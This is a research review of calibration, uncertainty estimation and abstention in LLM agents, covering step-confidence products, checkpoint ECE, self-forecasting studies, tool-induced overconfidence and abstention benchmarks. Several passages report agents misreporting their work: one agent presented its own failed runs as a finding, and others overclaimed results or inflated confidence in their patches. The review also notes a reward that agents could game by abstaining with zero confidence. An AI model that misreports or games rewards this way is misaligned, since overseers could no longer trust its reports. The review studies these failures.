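Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying the calibrated confidences of a task's steps doesn't guarantee a calibrated confidence for the whole task. One flip of a fair coin decides both steps of a task, and the agent reports a confidence of 1/2 in each. Suppose first that both steps succeed only on heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so the confidences are calibrated, and their product is 1/4. But the task succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. Now suppose that step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. The confidences are still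 calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(Y₁, Y₂).

The covariance is +1/4 in the first version of the coin example and −1/4 in the second. Confidence in the separate steps contains no information about the covariance.

The range of possible task success rates widens with more steps. If an agent takes ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the task succeeds about 60% of the time when errors are independent (0.95¹⁰), 95% when they always occur together, and 50% when no two ever occur in the same task. Better calibration of the steps can't narrow this range, because 95% is already the correct probability for each step.

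An agent's errors probably tend to occur together, as false claims in a long answer do. If so, multiplying the true success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate of the chance that the whole task succeeds.

The coin example also depends on what counts as a successful step. In the second version, step 1 achieves its own goal on heads but guarantees that step 2 will fail. Lin and colleagues point out that a step could instead count as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Step 1 would then never succeed, and a confidence of 1/2 in it would be miscalibrated. This definition removes the contradiction, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is working, and estimating that is as hard as estimating whether the task will succeed.

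### When the agent can repair a mistake

These calculations assume that a failed step ruins the task. Real agents retry failed calls and change their plans. Suppose the agent with ten independent steps can retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success. If it notices every failure, its success rate rises from 60% to 98%. If it notices only half of them, the rate rises to 77%. A failed query is easier to notice than a misread payslip because it usually returns an error message.

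*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) replaces the product with a Markov chain, a model in which an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure. Suppose that a working agent has a 60% chance of finishing the file correctly, a 30% chance of getting an error message and a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake. After an error message, it returns to work 80% of the time and fails otherwise. Its overall chance of success, r, satisfies

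r = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × r,

so r is 79%. It would be 60% if every error message ended the task.

The method estimates these probabilities from past trajectories. On seven sets of controlled traces, a chain fitted to half of the data predicted, to within about 5 percentage points, the share of runs in the other half that would succeed within a given number of steps. The paper leaves raw traces from standard agent benchmarks for later work. The chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. This can fail because an agent with a hidden error in its file may look just like an agent without one, so the paper includes a statistical check for whether earlier states still matter.

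Repairing a mistake also uses up steps. Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in planner calculated how many steps the agent still needed to finish, so the researchers could see when an action set it back. In about 60% of the episodes with a setback, the agent got back to where it had been before the first one. But only 10% of all episodes with a setback succeeded for one model, and 8% for the other. The researchers attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks may also cause both more setbacks and more failures.

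### How large can the error be?

If no step can be repaired, there is a product that gives the right answer. It multiplies the probability q_t that step t succeeds *given that every earlier step succeeded*. In the ten-step example where errors always occur together, q₁ is 0.95 and every later q is 1, which gives the correct 95%. The ordinary product goes wrong because it uses each step's overall success rate p_t instead. Lin and colleagues prove that

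|true success rate − product of the p_t| ≤ Σ |q_t − p_t|, summed from the second step on.

In the example, the bound is 9 × 0.05, or 45 percentage points, and the actual error is 35. They also show that

q_t − p_t = ρ_t × √(p_t(1 − p_t)) × √((1 − R_{t−1}) / R_{t−1}),

where R_{t−1} is the share of trajectories with no failure before step t, and ρ_t is the correlation between having no earlier failure and succeeding at step t. To use the bound, a developer therefore needs past trajectories in which someone has marked every step as right or wrong.

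The last factor grows as trajectories without a failure become rarer, so the bound soon stops being useful. With a 90% success rate per step and 20 steps, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the bound above 100 percentage points. Only about 14% of trajectories would reach the last step without a failure, which leaves little data for estimating the correlation. A developer with enough labels to estimate it might do better to model the success of the whole task directly.

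On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues counted a step as successful if it didn't set the agent back. For one model, the product implied that 49% of episodes would get through 20 steps without a setback, but 62% did. The bound allowed an error of 23 points. At 50 steps, the product was 14%, the actual figure was 27%, and the bound was 76 points. The product was too low in both cases, as expected when errors tend to occur together.

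But these products use measured success rates. A live system has only the agent's stated confidences, which are often too high, and multiplying them compounds the overconfidence. In another test, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. For mathematics questions answered in a single conversation, the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of its true success rates was 37%, and it got all four right 42% of the time. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 points, while treating errors as independent lowered it by only 5.

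### Checking calibration along the way

Lin and colleagues propose asking the agent after each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then comparing its answers with the final outcome. Their metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE), is the ordinary ECE computed on these answers. It needs only the outcomes of finished tasks, and it remains valid when agents repair their mistakes.

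The basic metric pools all checkpoints, so errors at different stages can cancel. The researchers therefore also compute the ECE for each step number and report the signed gap, which is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate.

They applied these measures to four models and three tasks, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's average estimate of its chance of success after the first step was 49%, and 66% of its attempts succeeded. Among the 15 attempts that reached a sixth step, its average estimate was 45%, but only 13% succeeded. The pooled ECE of 0.125 did not show this change from underconfidence to overconfidence. A correction fitted to the pooled answers cut the ECE to 0.028, but the gap at step six grew from 32 to 41 points.

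All four models were overconfident late in their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, was overconfident on HotpotQA from the first step.

The researchers also compared stated confidence with a baseline that knew only the step number. They fitted it to the outcomes of other trajectories.

| Model and task | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
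|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The differences on HotpotQA could be due to chance after a correction for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked outcomes clearly better than stated confidence, because successful attempts finish early and failing ones run towards the step limit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked outcomes better than the step number, despite an ECE of 0.248. The attempts were so short that the step number was uninformative (AUROC 0.495).

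The ECE comparison favours the baseline because the baseline had been fitted to outcomes and the stated confidences had not. The AUROC comparison has a different limitation. The baseline gives every unfinished task at a given step the same score, so a bank with 20 files at step ten can't use it to decide which one needs attention. Its high AUROC comes from comparing checkpoints at different steps. Stated confidence could have a lower AUROC and still help the bank choose between the 20 files, but the bank would have to test that separately.

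### Uncertainty from tools and users

An agent's result depends partly on things outside the model, such as a credit bureau that may return an old record or an applicant who may leave out a debt. Tools also affect an agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, a 2026 paper on agents that use tools, found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less overconfident. A program's output gives the agent a definite check on its work, whereas search results can be wrong or ambiguous.

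Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that researchers should measure the joint uncertainty of the whole trajectory, including what tools and users return. With entropy as the measure, the total is

U(trajectory) = U(request) + Σ [U(action | history) + U(observation | action, state)].

Most earlier methods leave out the request and the observations, then add up the uncertainties of the actions, average them or take the largest.

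Oh and colleagues tested such averages on simulated customer service, using two models in two domains. The AUROC for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and in many cases was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This may be partly because averages ignore what an action is for, even though a question to the customer, for example, can remove uncertainty from every later step.

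The full formula is hard to apply because the agent's model can't reliably estimate how uncertain other people's messages are. In the same tests, it assigned the customer's messages very different probabilities from those assigned by the model playing the customer. Even a perfect estimate of total uncertainty wouldn't be a probability of failure, because an agent can be unsure which of two documents to request first when either order works, or certain of a wrong figure.

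Some researchers hope to get further by splitting uncertainty into noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which nobody can reduce, and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which more information would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this split fails for interactive systems. If a payslip is missing, the uncertainty about the applicant's income looks like noise, because no amount of thought about the file will settle it. But the agent can ask for the payslip, which makes the same uncertainty look like ignorance. The label therefore depends on whether the agent plans to ask for more information.

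The split causes problems even without interaction. Suppose a model has only two theories left about a coin, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Its ignorance is at a maximum if measured by how much the theories disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues would prefer agents to identify what the user has left unspecified, ask about it, and explain any remaining doubt in words. They accept that the old terms are useful in training, and that plain numbers are better when another program must apply a threshold.

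Lin and colleagues keep the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different responses. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request and look up a missing fact. This view is compatible with most of what Kirchhof and colleagues say, provided the agent classifies its uncertainty by the action that would reduce it.

When a system has several components, their estimates can also contradict each other. One component might give an applicant a 70% chance of repaying while another, which has seen different documents, gives a 40% chance of default. Each estimate is reasonable alone, but together they add up to 110%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) found contradictions of this general kind in 33–94% of the groups of related estimates tested. A mathematical correction can replace the estimates with the nearest consistent set, though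 consistent estimates can still be wrong.

### What step scores are still good for

People often summarize confidence in a trajectory by its lowest step confidence. If the steps are calibrated and no failure can be repaired, this minimum is an upper limit on the chance that the task succeeds, because the chance that every step succeeds can't exceed the chance that the riskiest one does. For ten steps at 95%, the minimum is 95%, which is right only if the errors always occur together.

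Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three ways to summarize a standard agent's confidence across steps. On ALFWorld, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.306 for the last step's confidence, 0.286 for the average and 0.255 for the minimum. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it was 0.335, 0.342 and 0.329. The minimum can never be higher than the other two, so it may reduce an overconfident agent's ECE simply by being lower. It also wasn't always best, since one of the researchers' own methods had an ECE on WebShop of 0.262 with the minimum and 0.209 with the last step.

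The product of the step confidences can be useful for ranking even when it is wrong as a probability. In the ALFWorld tests by Lin and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the model's direct forecast of success. Part of this advantage probably comes from the step number, because the product shrinks with every step when confidences are below 1.

Step scores work better as inputs to a model fitted to the outcomes of finished tasks. For the chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the number of steps and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of the confidences. The expected calibration error fell from 0.36–0.53 for the plain product to 0.04–0.18. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a calibrator on the whole trajectory.

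Fitting can work with little data. On HotpotQA, fitting to the outcomes of 25 trajectories improved on the raw forecast's calibration in about three quarters of trials, and fitting to 200 did so in nearly all of them. More data did not improve the AUROC of either fitted method, one of which used only the raw forecast and the other only the step number. With a few hundred finished files, the bank could correct estimates that are too high or too low on average, but it would need a more informative signal to predict which files will go wrong.

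## How well do agents predict their own success?

When an agent predicts its own success, it can be overconfident, or it can fail to distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't. Rescaling the predictions can correct overconfidence but not the failure to distinguish between tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable models were no better on either measure, except within the Claude family.

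### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on longer tasks: 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

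The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before | Review after | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. It solved 22% of the tasks. Beforehand, it had estimated its chance of success at close to 100% for nearly all of them, and when it reviewed its patches, it estimated 77% on average.

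For all three models, the forecast made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add an option to a browser's dark mode. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

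Even the better AUROCs in the table are of limited use. Suppose the scores of successful and failed patches follow bell curves of equal width, and a manager accepts the higher-scoring half of Claude's patches. About 30% of the accepted patches would work if the scores came from the ordinary review and 35% if they came from the forecast, compared with 27% if the manager picked at random.

Looking for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for patches that worked and patches that didn't, so the review became less optimistic but no more informative. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed patches (by 16 points against 8 for Claude), as they should if the search finds real faults,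 but the difference could be due to chance. The bug search also cost about twice as much.

None of these reviews gave better predictions than using each model's overall success rate for every patch. Predicting a 27% chance of success for each of Claude's patches would give a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the bug-hunting review (lower is better).

Kaddour and colleagues also took estimates partway through tasks. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. But it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned successful attempts along with failing ones.

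Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift. They had ten models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on about 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed, so their AUROC first improved and then fell below its starting value. The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues had each agent judge its own work as it went along, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion.

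Only four of the ten models ranked their attempts significantly better after finishing than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length before answering were no better than the others at forecasting.

### Why search raises confidence and running code lowers it

*The Confidence Dichotomy* found that tools can raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers, depending on the tool. The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter model from memory, with a tool, and with the tool after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool well. They compared its average confidence on the questions it got wrong all three times. On HotpotQA, confidence in these wrong answers rose from 86% to 91% with a search tool, and to 97% after training. On a set of math problems, it fell from 97% to 91% when the model could run code, and to 89% after training.

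The researchers' explanation is that a faulty program often crashes, so the agent learns that something is wrong. A search almost always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like evidence even if it doesn't contain the answer. The agent may also become more confident simply because it searched. A credit bureau query is similar to a search because a record for the wrong person looks much like a record for the right one.

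This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model searched only for factual questions and ran code only for mathematics. Even so, 89% is still very high for answers that are all wrong.

To reduce the overconfidence, the researchers first tried the RLCR reward, which combines accuracy with the Brier score. It improved calibration but made the model much less accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091, while its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong, so an agent can avoid penalties by giving up on hard questions and reporting zero confidence.

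Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²),

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂c²,

where c is the stated confidence and β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A right answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. Suppose that β₁ and β₂ both equal β and the agent honestly reports its probability p of being right. Its expected reward is p + βp², compared with p² under RLCR. Improving from no chance to a 10% chance on a hard question is therefore worth more than 0.10, where before it was worth only 0.01. (If β₁ and β₂ differ, the agent can earn more by misreporting its confidence.)

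With this reward, the same model had 45.5% accuracy on Natural Questions and an ECE of 0.303. Its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699, which rescaling alone couldn't have achieved. All three measures improved, but the model was still badly overconfident.

The improvement carried over to a separate set of factual questions, where the ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The researchers also report better calibration when they moved the trained agents from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search, with accuracy almost unchanged. They trained a new agent for mathematics with the same reward, and its calibration improved too. Because that agent was trained separately, the result doesn't show that an agent trained on search would be well calibrated when it runs code. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all the questions had short, checkable answers.

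### Calibrators that read the whole trajectory

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the agent's success without changing the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the trajectory and converts the total into a probability. The 48 features come from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. They include how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. The regression is trained on finished tasks that another language model labeled as successes or failures. That model agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

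The table compares the version that drops uninformative features with two simpler methods: the agent's stated confidence and the temperature-scaled average token probability in the last step. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Trajectory calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
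| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, using the trajectory improved the ranking but added almost nothing to calibration beyond what rescaling achieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, it improved calibration but barely improved the ranking. Temperature scaling may have done so badly on this exam, where agents mostly fail, because its usual form can lower a high confidence towards 50% but no further. A logistic regression includes a constant that can lower every forecast as far as necessary. Most of the gain on the exam probably comes from learning that success is rare, since the calibrator was hardly better than the other methods at identifying the rare successes.

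The results on new tasks show a similar split. When the researchers trained the calibrator on SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, it did slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on the exam, but their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.645 and 0.644. Only the ranking carried over, so a few graded exam answers might have been enough to correct the overall level. Between SimpleQA and GPQA, both the ranking and the overall level got worse.

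The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. It was better calibrated than a calibrator trained on GAIA (ECE of 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was slightly better than the 0.250 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

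A bank that has no labelled trajectories could use scores that need no training. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several such scores on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Scores based on token probabilities were erratic. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging the score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

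Asking the model to assess its finished trajectory worked better in most settings. So did running the task again and comparing the runs, as semantic entropy does for answers. One simple comparison divides the number of distinct actions the two runs share by the number that appear in either. If the bank's agent requests a payslip, queries the bureau and drafts a letter in one run but skips the payslip request in another, the score is 2/3. When Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best comparison score for each model and task set, the AUROC averaged 0.705, compared with 0.691 for the best self-assessments. A developer who had to choose a score in advance would do somewhat worse.

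Another score uses a language model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Its AUROC was 0.87 for one model on the airline tasks but 0.34 for a different model on the telecoms tasks. The second model succeeded only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs, and agreement between them did not indicate success. Repeated runs also need a simulated environment, because the bank can't send an applicant four decision letters to compare them.

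### Newer models and their own work

The models in these experiments are older than the best ones now available, but recent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, suggest that newer agents still misjudge their work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". These examples show overclaiming, but not how often it happens or how well the agents' stated probabilities would match their results.

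*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. An agent's output still needs checking, so it matters that the agent may not be a fair judge of it. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own output. A bank should therefore be wary of letting an agent choose between its own draft and an underwriter's.

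A preference for their own work doesn't seem to be the main cause of agents' overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models favoured GPT's patches, which were also more likely to work in the main experiment. Both were overconfident whoever had written the patch, so using a different model as the reviewer would not have removed the overconfidence.

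### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Bouchard and Chauhan state that they didn't test whether acting on their scores improves outcomes. Barkan and colleagues did study decisions, by offering each model a series of nine simulated programming contracts. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and the model learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting everything or nothing would therefore earn zero on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn a model an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

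Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at recognizing which tasks it could do. It made more money by declining more of the contracts it already rated as less likely to succeed. Suppose a model would earn nothing by accepting all 100 contracts. If it instead accepts 50 and can do 32 of them, it earns $14. Sonnet's ranking of the contracts was useful from the start, but it had not acted on the ranking because its forecasts were too high.

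Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their estimates. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, its expected gain from a contract is $0.60, so accepting is rational given that estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the actual expected gain is zero. The researchers tested for rationality by looking for a threshold that separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the model's profits so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

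The thresholds also show how much the models disliked losses. At the threshold p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. A threshold of 50% would mean that a dollar lost counts as much as a dollar gained. At 80%, the loss counts four times as much. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which is why a small drop in their forecasts could cause a large drop in the number of contracts they accepted.

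Calling the decisions "rational" is a fairly weak claim here, because any threshold between 0 and 100% implies a preference for more money over less. The finding is that the decisions were consistent with the forecasts. The models wrote both in the same reply, which may have made them more consistent.

The experiment shows that an overconfident agent can earn more by becoming more selective, but not that a calibration method would have the same effect. The models changed their behaviour in response to their own wins and losses, and they had been instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. A direct test would correct the forecasts with data from earlier tasks, apply a fixed threshold to the corrected forecasts and compare the profits. The bank could run this test on old loan files if it also counted the cost of the underwriters' time.

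## Do language models know when not to answer?

A bank has two ways to stop its chatbot from giving doubtful answers. It can compute a confidence score for each answer and withhold answers below a threshold, as in classical selective prediction. Or it can rely on the chatbot's training or an instruction in its prompt to produce "I don't know" as the reply. Researchers call both abstention, but a threshold gives the bank more control.

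With a score, the bank can try every threshold on a set of graded answers. For each threshold, it plots the error rate among the answers it would send (selective risk) against the share of questions it would answer (coverage). The bank can then choose any point on this risk-coverage curve without changing the model. A chatbot trained to say "I don't know" gives only one point, such as 10% errors at 80% coverage. If the bank wants 5% errors, it has to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, then measure risk and coverage again.

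*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains how training fixes this point. A common method gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward for answering is

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). This is Chow's rule for classifiers in another form. A penalty of 1 trains the model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. A bank that wanted a cut-off of 80% would need a new training run with a penalty of 4.

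*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the extra training runs. Its method trains the model to state a confidence c with every answer, and the user applies a threshold t afterwards. For any one threshold, a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining makes it worth answering when p is at least t. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

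right answer: c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²,

wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c².

RLCR's reward combines accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how accurate the model's confidence is. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence is the same as rewarding it for good abstention at every threshold at once.

### Errors that an entropy threshold misses

A threshold can't remove errors that the score fails to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied what this does to abstention. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. For each target error rate, they chose the loosest threshold that met the target on held-out questions, then measured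 the error rate on new ones. (This procedure does not guarantee that the error rate will stay below the target.)

Many of Qwen3 4B's answers had an entropy of exactly zero, including a good number of wrong ones. Ties like these limit how low the error rate can go. If 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers must accept all 400, with an error rate of 15%, and no threshold can achieve 10%. AUROC can be high despite this problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3 4B on the general questions.

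Ministral 8B also had a floor on its error rate for biomedical questions. None of the entropy-based scores could bring the rate down to 15% unless the model declined nearly every question. When the researchers set stricter targets, the error rate stayed well above them.

To fix this, they added an internal probe trained to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe gave different scores to answers tied at zero entropy. On the general questions, it ranked answers better than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844) and worse for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each added information. Combining them generally improved the risk-coverage curve and brought error rates closer to their targets. The main exception was the hardest set of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help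 meet the targets. The study covered only questions with short answers.

### More reasons to abstain

A classifier abstains when it is unsure which label is right. A generator may also get a question that has no right answer, or one that nobody could answer without more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six such situations. The examples here are questions a bank's customers might ask.

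| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What will interest rates be in ten years? |
| False premise | Why did you abolish the early repayment fee? (The bank still charges it.) |
| Answer may have changed since training | What is your mortgage rate today? |
| Subjective question | Is it wrong to borrow money for a holiday? |
| Missing details | I earn £3,000 a month. Can I afford this loan? |
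| Unclear intent | How long does it take? |

The bank can't tell from a low confidence score which of these situations it is in, and the best reply depends on the situation. The chatbot should correct a false premise if the question contains one, and ask for the size of the loan if that is missing.

Abstention is harder to measure in a generator than in a classifier, because a generator can also hedge or answer only part of a question. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that expresses uncertainty or gives a partial answer. They had a small language model label each response, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If it mislabels abstentions and answers at the same rate, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models' abstention rates would be measured as about 15.

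AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers made some of these by taking problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question in each problem. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could achieve perfect recall by never answering anything, but the models tested rarely abstained on answerable questions.

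The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more unnecessary abstentions, so a bank could try that first.

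### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details.

Versions of Tülu 3 released from successive stages of its training suggest a possible cause. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly raised recall, except on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results then lowered it. The researchers suspect that rewarding only clear-cut correct results makes models worse at handling questions that have no clear-cut answer.

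Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while their non-reasoning counterparts were better at abstaining. The difference between the two skills also changes when a model gets better at answering, so it doesn't measure abstention alone. But the reasoning models also recognized unanswerable questions less reliably than human volunteers did, even though they typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning before carrying on.

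The researchers therefore trained four models with a reward that penalizes such continued reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k) / n,

where a is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when it should, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Recall rose by roughly 15 to 18 points on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The reasoning also became 44% shorter.

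A simpler reward that used only a, with no length penalty, also raised recall and lowered accuracy by 2 points. So the main benefit probably came from training on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the examples, and giving credit for abstaining on them. If so, reasoning training doesn't have to make abstention worse.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested a different effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. They asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about additions that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. In some tests the models could search an older copy of the wiki, and in others they had to rely on memory.

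One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. A good response was that the documents didn't mention it. Qwen3 32B instead answered that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no information on whether the item existed. A bank's chatbot would make the same mistake if it told a customer that a savings account launched last week didn't exist.

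Without documents, turning on reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models where it was optional, and raised it for none. The average fall was 14 percentage points, and in just over half of the lost abstentions, the model instead denied the question's premise. The result changed when the researchers counted these denials as abstentions, so it depends partly on the scoring.

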